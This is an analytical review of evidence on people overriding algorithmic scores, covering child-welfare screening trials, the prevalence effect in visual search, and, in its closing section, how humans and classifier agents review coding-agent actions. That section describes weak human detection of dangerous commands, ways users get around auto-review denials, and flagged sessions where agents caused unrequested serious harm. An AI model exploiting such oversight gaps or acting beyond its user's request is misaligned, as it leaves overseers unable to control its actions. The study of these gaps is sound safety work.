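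The 15-point threshold produced one of the largest gaps of any threshold the researchers tried. They had a good reason to choose it, since it would have led to about as many investigations as workers actually carried out. Workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score would have been at every threshold from 10 to 20.

Most of the reduction came from investigating fewer Black children. Compared with the hypothetical rule, workers screened in about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children, counting a child once for each report. Workers disagreed with the rule in both directions. They screened out 22% of Black children whom the rule would have screened in, and screened in another 13% whom it would have screened out.

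In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole referral and allowed for the score's limitations. That may explain the smaller gap, but the researchers interviewed only 13 people, in 2021, and the tool had changed since the decisions in the data were made.

The gap could also have shrunk without any good judgement. Suppose workers had ignored the rule for 55% of children and decided each of those cases by tossing the same weighted coin. The gap would have fallen from 20 points to 9, as it did in reality, but the investigations would have been much worse at reaching children in danger. To judge whether the workers' overrides were wise, we also need to know whether they chose the right families.

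It's not clear how much of the remaining gap reflects unequal treatment. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers were more likely to screen in Black children at the same assessed risk. Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference after adjusting for more features of the referral. Both studies relied on records that may reflect past discrimination, so adjusting for those records could hide some of it.

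### Were the workers' decisions more accurate?

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's score predicted its target outcomes better than workers' decisions did. The workers' overrides therefore came with a smaller racial gap but lower accuracy on this measure.

However, workers were deciding whether a child needed a visit now, not predicting whether the agency would remove the child within two years. If an investigator visits and helps a family cope, the child may stay at home, and the measure could count the visit as a mistake.

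Screening out a child affects the outcome as well as whether anyone records it, which makes the selective labels problem worse. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. But the agency is less likely to remove a child it hasn't investigated. Suppose the score would have screened in 100 children whom workers screened out, and an investigation would have led the agency to remove 20 of them. Without an investigation, it might remove only 5, and the measure would understate the score's accuracy. The measure could also overstate it, because children whom workers screen out are probably more likely to be reported again. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what would have happened if workers had decided differently.

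Other measures of accuracy are also mixed. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, the share of investigations that led to services, which is roughly a hit rate, rose modestly from 14% to 17% after the tool arrived. A county-commissioned evaluation, summarised by Cheng and colleagues, concluded that the tool had improved accuracy for children whom workers screened in but may have slightly reduced it for those they screened out. It also found that the tool had reduced racial disparities in screening but may have increased racial disparities in accuracy.

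These results compare the periods before and after the tool was introduced. They don't compare overrides with decisions that followed the score, and none of the Allegheny studies can show that overriding made decisions more accurate overall.

### A trial of access to the score

The strongest evidence about children's safety comes from a randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). In the county studied, three or four teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of families, the team could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers.

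Workers did not have to open the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. The teams screened in about 30% of referrals, and access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation. Any improvement therefore had to come from choosing better which families to investigate or from handling them differently.

The researchers measured harm with Colorado hospital records. This avoids much of the difficulty in Allegheny, because a hospital can record an injury whether or not anyone has investigated the family. When teams had access to the score, injury-related hospitalisations fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%. A broader index of harm, which included abuse and neglect identified by doctors, also fell. Harm differed about half as much between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer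 families.

These results are good evidence that access to a score can improve outcomes, but the estimated effect is surprisingly large. The figures imply that about 21% of children in the comparison group had an injury-related hospitalisation, and that access to the score prevented about 60 such hospitalisations per 1,000 children. The teams investigated about 300 families or children per 1,000. Even if the score had led them to investigate an entirely different 300, they would have needed to prevent one extra hospitalisation for every five investigations to explain the effect. The true effect may be smaller than the estimate. The score may also have helped in other ways, such as improving the follow-up steps teams recorded for each referral.

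In their written notes, the teams paid more attention to things the score didn't capture, such as new allegations in the call and which adult had custody. They also discussed all the children in the referral more. They did not investigate more high-scoring children, so these results did not come from obeying the score. Most of the benefit came from complicated referrals, including those where workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and so left the team more time to consider the current allegation.

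Race affected investigations less when teams could see the score. Without the score, teams had tended to investigate Black children even when their risk was scored as low, but with it they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The researchers found no measurable increase in harm. The score helped people reduce inequality in their own decisions, whereas in Allegheny people had reduced the inequality that a score would have produced.

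The trial also comes closer than the Allegheny studies to testing downward overrides. Among children with high scores, workers who could see the score identified some who later suffered little harm. Grimon and Mills conclude that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped. But the score predicted removal from home, while the researchers measured harm from hospital records. A neglected child may be likely to enter foster care even if never injured, so a low rate of hospitalisation doesn't prove that the scores were wrong.

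The trial also didn't include a group of families for whom the score alone made the decision. The researchers estimated the best results such a policy could have achieved, and found that the teams with access to the score did at least as well. The estimates of harm are too imprecise to be sure that the teams did better. The trial randomised access to the score, so its main result concerns the benefit of seeing a score and doesn't isolate the benefit of overriding one.

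### What workers said when they disagreed with the score

Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show how workers reacted when a similar tool disagreed with them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. It told those teams to discuss the family's history and the new report first, then look at the score before making their final decision.

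Workers welcomed a score that matched their view and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. But the worker and the score can both be wrong, and people who look for errors only when they disagree with the score will miss those cases.

Mid-range scores had little influence, so the score was least useful in the referrals where workers were unsure and might have needed it most. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as useless. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to decide what level of risk justified an investigation, but nobody discussed them.

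When a score was far from what they expected, workers usually explained why it must be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to parents' drinking, or that it didn't reflect the family's present situation. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

Some of these explanations were sound. The model did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been hurt or that a divorce had made things worse. Workers also knew which families were already getting help. In other cases, workers misunderstood the tool. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this model didn't use criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training material.

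The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In both, the team had planned to screen out the referral but looked further because the score was high (16 in one case and 20 in the other). The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions. With only 207 referrals, they could have missed a moderate one, but the transcripts show that the score rarely changed anyone's mind.

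We don't know whether the workers were right, because the study did not follow what happened to the children. A plausible reason for an override isn't enough to show that a worker has detected an error, because someone inventing an excuse to ignore the model can sound much like someone who has correctly spotted a gap in it.

The recordings don't necessarily conflict with the large benefits in *Better Together?*, even though they seem to. In Douglas County, workers saw the score only after they had discussed the case, so it could do little to direct their attention. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and workers knew that researchers were watching. Eiermann and colleagues describe a larger trial in the same county that found a modest effect. Workers who could see the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals, but they screened out low-risk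 ones about as often as before.

### When teams saw the score only in the morning

In another county in the western United States, the effect appeared at the other end of the scale. In a draft paper, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a tool the county introduced in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

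The researchers report that teams using the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals. The estimated reduction was about 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. The teams also tended to send low-risk families to a less formal assessment instead of a full investigation. The score had no clear effect on whether teams screened in high-risk referrals. Its influence faded over time, even though teams were using it more often.

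If these results are right, the tool mainly saved families from unnecessary investigations, but the design is too weak to be confident. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams screened in 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Morning teams might have screened in more referrals even before then, and ruling this out would require comparing the two groups over that earlier period. The draft's abstract says that the researchers made this comparison, while its discussion says that unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

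The results for later referrals also conflict. In one analysis, children were about 3 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the score. But in another table, 56% of the children whose team had used the score were reported again, compared with 51% of the others. Vaithianathan leads the team that developed the Allegheny and Douglas County tools, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

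Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether teams treated the score's coloured risk categories as recommendations, though the county had never said which decision went with which colour. They compared referrals just below and just above each boundary, where the underlying risk was almost the same. Crossing from "high" to "very high", which turned the display from orange to red, made teams more likely to screen in a referral and to order a formal investigation. This comparison avoids the draft's biggest weakness because it doesn't depend on morning and afternoon teams being alike. But they found no effect at most boundaries, and crossing from "very low" to "low" made teams less likely to screen in a referral. It's hard to see why a higher risk rating would have that effect, so chance may explain some of these results, including the one for red.

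## How do triage and overriding change reviewers' own accuracy?

Overrides change how often reviewers see real problems, and people who rarely see them tend to miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, such as luggage X-rays, and it is less clear whether the effect also occurs when people check paperwork. Seeing an item's score may also change how carefully reviewers examine it.

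### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can miss a problem because she can't tell it from a harmless item, or because she wants more evidence before she calls anything a problem. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes.

Suppose every item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, which she could mark on a scale. Harmless items produce impressions scattered around 0, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Problems produce impressions with the same spread around a higher average, called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better she can discriminate, and at d′ = 0 she is guessing. She calls an item a problem when her impression exceeds some point *k*, her criterion. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

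sensitivity = Φ(d′ − *k*) and false-positive rate = Φ(−*k*)

The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate in her queue, *p*. An impression of strength *x* is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a problem as from a harmless item. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should call the item a problem when that ratio exceeds the odds against a problem, (1 − *p*)/*p*. Solving for *x* gives her criterion:

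*k* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ d′

With d′ = 2, the results are:

| Base rate in the queue | Criterion | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. At a base rate of 1% she misses 90 of every 100 problems, and she is right to do so if all errors count the same. In 10,000 items she makes about 95 errors. If she had kept the criterion suited to a 50% base rate, she would have missed only 16 problems, but she would also have flagged almost 1,600 harmless items.

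Most agencies consider missing a weapon worse than opening a harmless box. If a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, we divide the odds in the formula by *R*, which lowers the criterion. At a 1% base rate, a reviewer who treats a miss as 20 times as bad catches 58% of problems, and one who treats it as 99 times as bad catches 84%. In principle, then, reviewers could stay alert in a nearly empty queue by keeping in mind how much worse a miss is.

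### What happens when targets become rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered, noisy images meant to resemble baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. False alarms were less common when tools were rare, as expected if the volunteers then needed more evidence before reporting a tool. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of bags. Misses rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

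These changes are large but smaller than the formula predicts. If false alarms were as common as misses at the 50% base rate in the first experiment, the volunteers had a d′ of about 3. An error-minimising searcher with that d′ would miss 53% of the tools at a 1% base rate. Real searchers seem to shift their criterion in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far.

Reviewers can miss rare kinds of problem even when problems overall are common. In another of their experiments, Wolfe and colleagues put a target in half the images but made some kinds of target much rarer than others. Volunteers missed 11% of the common kind, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in data from a mobile game about airport screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92%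 of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see.

The most complete summary is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference in criterion of 1.8. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. The data did not show a smaller shift in criterion among professionals than among novices.

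The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. The larger and more precise studies found the smallest shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Searchers may stop too soon. Eye-tracking work reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects when targets are rare. They may also press the "nothing here" button out of habit. A June 2026 study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes the misses to lapses of attention instead. That is a little hard to reconcile with the steady d′ in the meta-analysis, since a reviewer whose mind has wandered should discriminate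 worse. But attention may fade more in a real job, where the working day is much longer than a laboratory session.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so the best evidence about workplaces comes from a study of breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session.

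The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, compared with 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those 7 were detectable.

The clinic and the session differed in more than base rate. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. But a change of criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the error rates. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. Taken at face value, the error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. If only the criterion had changed, a fall in false alarms to 20% should have raised misses to about 17%, but the clinic's miss rate was 30%. The estimates are rough, with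 only 50 cases of each kind, but interruptions or tiredness in the clinic may account for some of the difference.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, an overview of this work, reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical cancer tests and among newly trained airport screeners. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), the trainees examined five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and that some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

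*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports one exception, in which ten radiologists missed the most frequent type of lesion more often than rarer ones. Rare lesions tend to be more serious in screening, so the radiologists may have looked harder for them. The formula would predict this for people who give more weight to misses with more serious consequences.

### Does the effect carry over to paperwork?

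An officer reading a container scan is doing a difficult visual search. Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016), in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, point out that a 40-foot container holds about 67.6 cubic metres, roughly a thousand times as much as a piece of hand luggage, and that a handgun takes up a tiny part of the image. An officer checking whether a declared price is plausible is instead deciding which of two categories an item belongs to.

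In tasks like that, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous range, without feedback on whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline items in it. An officer who sees fewer and fewer gross undervaluations might start to treat small ones as suspicious, which would raise false alarms rather than misses. When people in the experiments got feedback after each item, the usual prevalence effect returned.

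It is therefore reasonable to expect the prevalence effect in scans and physical searches, but the direction is uncertain for document checks, child-protection referrals and other judgements by category. The direction probably depends on what reviewers learn about their past decisions.

### How overrides feed back into examinations

Overrides set the base rate in the queue that examiners review. The next table uses the same queue of 1,000 declarations and the same swaps, but with imperfect examiners who have a d′ of 2, know the queue's base rate and minimise total errors.

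| Queue | Base rate | Problems in the queue | Sensitivity | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 12% | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Informed swap | 13.4% | 134 | 53% | 71 |
| Random swap | 9.8% | 98 | 46% | 45 |
| Adverse swap | 8.2% | 82 | 42% | 34 |
| 200 random additions, no waivers | 10.2% | 122 | 46% | 57 |

The examiners' response amplifies the effect of the overrides. If sensitivity had stayed at 50%, the informed swap would have produced 67 findings instead of 71, and the random swap 49 instead of 45. In the last row, reviewers added 200 low-scored declarations without waiving any. This added 2 problems to the queue, but the examiners found 3 fewer, even though they had as much time per declaration as before.

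These figures are an upper estimate because people shift their criterion less than the formula predicts. Most experiments compared base rates 25 to 48 percentage points apart, and across those experiments each extra point of difference added about 0.05 to the standardised shift in criterion. If that also held for small differences, lowering a queue's base rate from 12% to 10% would produce a standardised shift of about 0.1, which an agency would hardly notice.

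The effect should matter more when overrides determine most of what a particular team sees. Suppose an office sends all 200 upward overrides to a separate team. If 20 of them are problems, the team's base rate is 10% and its sensitivity under the model is 46%. If the reviewers instead chose the 200 declarations at random, the team would see about 2 problems and catch each with a probability of about 9%. A month without a finding would then be weak evidence that those declarations were clean.

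The kind of problem that overrides bring in also matters. The experiments with several kinds of target suggest that finding many undervalued shoes won't keep examiners alert to weapons. In the earlier example, an informed swap replaced six serious problems in the queue with twenty minor ones. Serious problems would then be rarer in the queue, and examiners might well miss a larger share of those that remained.

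### Choosing an item and being handed one

A reviewer who pulls an item in for examination usually suspects it. If she examines it herself, she starts out thinking a problem is more likely than a colleague who receives the same item in a batch. She should therefore need less evidence to flag a problem, so she will find more problems and raise more false alarms.

Suppose both examiners have a d′ of 2 and review the 200 declarations from the informed swap, 20 of which have problems. The examiner who chose the declarations thinks half are bad, so she catches about 17 of the 20 but also flags about 29 harmless ones. A colleague who correctly expects a 10% rate catches 9 and flags 3 harmless ones. The chooser reports 46 problems and the colleague reports 12. If nobody verifies the findings, the chooser's overrides will look almost four times as productive.

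These numbers are only an illustration, and none of the experiments above tested self-chosen items. Reviewers' effort can also differ even when their criterion stays the same, as may have happened in Senegal's tax audits. An agency that wants to know whether its upward overrides are well chosen would do better to have someone else examine the items without being told who picked them.

### What seeing the score does

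A good score is evidence, so a reviewer who takes it into account isn't making a mistake. In the running example, 12% of high-scored declarations have problems, compared with 0.9% of low-scored ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who knows these rates and minimises errors will catch 50% of the problems among high-scored declarations and only 9% of those among low-scored ones.

Being less suspicious of low-lane cases may be efficient, but it ruins the low lane as a test of the score. The true problem rate is about 13 times as high in the high lane as in the low lane, but the rate of problems found would be almost 80 times as high, because examiners find a smaller share of the problems in the low lane. The score would seem far better than it is because it had influenced the examinations used to judge it. Hiding the original risk signals from examiners, as the trial in Pakistan does, prevents this.

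Anchoring means starting from a given number and adjusting too little for other evidence. A reviewer could do this by counting the score twice, once when she forms an expectation and again when she lets the score influence how she reads the documents. A declaration in the high lane has a 12% chance of a problem. Counting the score's likelihood ratio of 6.7 a second time would raise her estimate to 48%. She would then catch 83% of the problems in the high lane instead of 50%, but she would also flag about 130 of its 880 harmless declarations instead of about 20. In the low lane, she would catch only 4% of the problems.

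Automation bias goes further than anchoring, but the Allegheny hotline workers evidently resisted it when scores were too low.

*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two chest X-ray studies that come close to testing the effect of expectation alone. Each had 22 experienced radiologists read 30 films, 15 of which were abnormal. The experimenters varied the number they said were abnormal between 9, 15 and 22. Readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal film when told that 9 films were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were.

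A statement about risk nearly doubled the time experts spent on harmless films. But it did not make them measurably more accurate, according to a summary of this earlier work by Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016). Each reading included 15 abnormal films, so the studies could have missed a modest effect. The readers may also have noticed that the films didn't match what they had been told.

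The result suggests that reviewers in a queue will spend less time on items labeled "low", and that the harm depends on whether they needed that time. A radiologist may see all she needs on a single film in a few seconds, but an officer who opens three boxes instead of thirty will miss anything in the other twenty-seven. A label on each item could also have a stronger effect than a statement about a whole batch, because the reviewer sees a new prompt with each item. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the things that alter the prevalence effect, but did not estimate by how much.

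### Do inserted test items help?

If reviewers miss problems because they seldom see any, an obvious remedy is to show them more. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which superimposes pictures of weapons on X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells screeners that the pictures were fake. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes it as a way to make threats seem more common to screeners, so that they keep searching.

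Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When 50 test displays were added, with feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no measurable rise in false alarms. It made no detectable difference whether the test displays came in a block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the session, with a T in all of them.

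Test items improved detection only of the kinds of target they included. In the next experiment, 160 students searched for two targets, T and O. When all the test items were of one kind, detection of that kind improved most and detection of the other didn't improve at all. Detection of a target improved somewhat even when it made up only 20% of the test items. An agency that inserts only pictures of guns should therefore not expect its officers to become better at finding drugs.

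Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, helped to show why. Detection rose from 68% to 76%. The students did not inspect more items before giving up, but they looked earlier at things that resembled the frequent test target. Becker and colleagues conclude that test items guide the search and don't change the criterion. The eye movements are better evidence for this than the flat false-alarm rate, which is weak support because false alarms were so rare. If the rate started at 1%, a change of criterion big enough to explain the gain would have raised it only to about 1.8%.

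The 50 scattered test displays also sharply raised the share of displays containing a target, from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 1,000 declarations with 120 problems, an office would have to insert about 173 fake problems. It could do that with scan images, but hardly with containers that officers unpack by hand. For cargo, the technique was at an early stage when Rogers and colleagues reviewed it in 2016, and researchers relied on experts to merge threat and cargo images manually.

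Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each image, although double reading has had mixed results elsewhere and requires twice the labour.

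Becker and colleagues also review attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Showing searchers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not help. Filming them improved detection overall but did not change the gap between rare and common targets. Requiring searchers to pick the most target-like item in every display eliminated the gap, but such a pick amounts to a false alarm whenever there is no target. When a later study had searchers then decide whether the item they had picked was really a target, the gap returned.

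### Workload

A longer queue can reduce d′ itself if reviewers have less time to gather evidence. Suppose haste cuts it from 2 to 1.5 in the queue with a 12% base rate. The error-minimising reviewer's sensitivity then falls from 50% to 28%. If a manager told her to be more suspicious, she could get back to 50%, but she would flag almost three times as many harmless items as she did when she had enough time. She needs more time or better information to restore d′, whereas she can change her criterion without either.

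This makes it risky to judge hurried reviewers by their misses alone. Two examiners may both catch half the problems, one because she examines carefully and the other because she flags many items. Comparing their false-positive rates would distinguish them.

### Feedback

Feedback can make reviewers miss more problems. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about 1.0 larger on their standardised scale when experimenters told people after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless, so people learn to expect harmless items. In experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, low prevalence made both novices and experts less willing to call a cell cancerous when they got feedback, but had no significant effect when they got none.

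The emphasis of feedback seems to matter. In a mammography task with few cancers, summaries that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed made them call too many images abnormal, reversing the usual effect. An October 2025 study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, also reports a benefit from false feedback. An agency could hardly mislead its staff this way for long, but it could report real misses more prominently than correct releases. It is unknown whether honest periodic summaries work. The meta-analysis found no reliable effect of summaries, but all six of its estimates for them came from one publication.

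Reviewers get lopsided feedback on their overrides. A targeter who holds a shipment can learn what the examination found, but she normally learns nothing about a shipment she waives. A month of adverse waivers would therefore look the same to her as a month of informed ones.

About nine in ten of the shipments she holds are recorded as "conform", including some whose problems the examiner missed. This feedback can teach her that she holds too many shipments, but never that she releases the wrong ones, so it pushes her towards releasing more. If she trusts an importer without good reason, each uneventful release will seem to confirm her judgement, and she will grow surer of it with experience. To discover such mistakes, she would need to see examination results for shipments she wanted to release.

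## What is known about overrides when people review AI outputs and actions?

In one large experiment, people who reviewed an AI system's actions missed most of the dangerous ones. That result is about how well people examine what reaches them, and there is less evidence about overrides. The developers of two coding tools describe how users can overrule an automated reviewer, but their published results don't include how often those users are right.

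### How a coding agent's actions reach a person

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work for a user, including editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Most commands are harmless, but some could delete a database or send passwords to a stranger, so the software checks certain actions before they run.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, can act without asking inside a sandbox, a restricted area, but must request approval for anything outside it, such as contacting a website. The request can go to the user or, since April 2026, to a second AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer method in 4 cases and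 stopped to ask the user in 3. Users would otherwise have had to answer all 720 requests.

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar arrangement called auto mode. Anthropic explains that in manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

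A user who rejects a request the software sent her is only reviewing it. She overrides the software when she changes which actions it sends for review or approves something the automated reviewer has denied.

Users can change what gets reviewed by writing a standing rule that turns off permission prompts for a type of command. Unlike a customs waiver for a single shipment, a standing rule approves every future action that fits it, before anyone has seen those actions. In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule, and many of the rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

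The user can also overrule a denial. OpenAI's manual for the feature, *Auto-review*, says that she can pick a recent denial from a list and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent then reviews the action again, with her approval as added information, and can still refuse if policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. Claude Code's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command herself, and the agent's records may not show that she overruled anything.

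Organisations can also set rules in Claude Code. Anthropic warns that a developer's own exception can override her employer's "soft" block, but not an outright ban.

Both tools keep some record of these decisions. Codex lists up to ten recent denials per conversation and saves transcripts by default. The Claude Code log that Anthropic describes records each acceptance or rejection and whether it came from a setting or the user, but has no field for the user's reason. An organisation could use this log to count the actions that standing rules released, but would have to investigate further to learn whether releasing them was wise. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI monitors user overrides but give no figures.

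### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Partly because of this difference, Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it sees, yet it denied 90% of the actions in a synthetic test of overeager behaviour, such as irreversible deletions. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, because even a safe plan may not be what they wanted. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them requests already known to be dangerous.

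In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers reviewed an AI's permission requests. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, and so could the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare.

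The experiment compared only sensitivity. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% also requires the false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but developers protecting their own work might catch considerably more than 13.6%.

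Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged and a model then graded. By that grading, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate for auto mode would be lower even if it were no safer.

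### Posts on social media

Software also sorts posts on large social media platforms, typically removing some, sending doubtful ones to human moderators and leaving the rest alone. Users can re-route posts. A user who reports a post that the software rated harmless makes an upward override if the report sends it to a moderator. An author who appeals an automatic removal is asking for a human review that the software skipped. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how many decisions they reverse.

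These counts have the selective labels problem, because authors choose which removals to appeal. If authors appeal 100 of 1,000 removals and moderators, judging every appeal correctly, restore 40 posts, the reversal rate is 40%. But the share of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, depending on how many of the 900 unappealed removals were wrong. The true share is probably below 40%, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some authors with a good case won't appeal either.

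A lack of reports is also ambiguous. If the software rated a post harmless and nobody reported it, the post may be harmless, or it may have reached only people who liked it.

### Routing by who is more likely to be wrong

The customs and child-protection scores in earlier sections estimate how likely an item is to be a problem. When a machine can make the final decision itself, a different score may be more useful. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed routing each item by how much worse a person would do than the machine. If *f*(*x*) is the expected error when a person decides item *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the expected error when the machine decides it, the score is

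τ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)

The machine takes the items with the highest scores, and people take the rest. Consider three medical scans with invented error rates:

| Scan | Doctor's error | Machine's error | Score in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | +8 |
| B | 12% | 20% | −8 |
| C | 40% | 30% | +10 |

If a doctor has time to read only one scan, it should be B. A system that sent the doctor the scan the machine was least sure about would choose C, which the doctor is more likely than the machine to get wrong.

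Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those. The time saved let several doctors review each difficult image, which lowered the human error rate *f* for those images.

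The displacement rule can use the same score. When a reviewer has time for a fixed number of items, she should swap one for another only if she would improve on the machine's result more for the new item than for the one she gives up. To judge this, she needs to know something about her own errors as well as the machine's. Raghu and colleagues could estimate both because several doctors had independently graded each test image, which few organisations could afford for their daily work. The doctors graded the images but did not try to change the routing, so the study did not measure overrides.

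### What routing by confidence assumes about people

Many newer systems use a simpler rule, where the machine decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. This rule accounts for the machine's likely error but not the person's.

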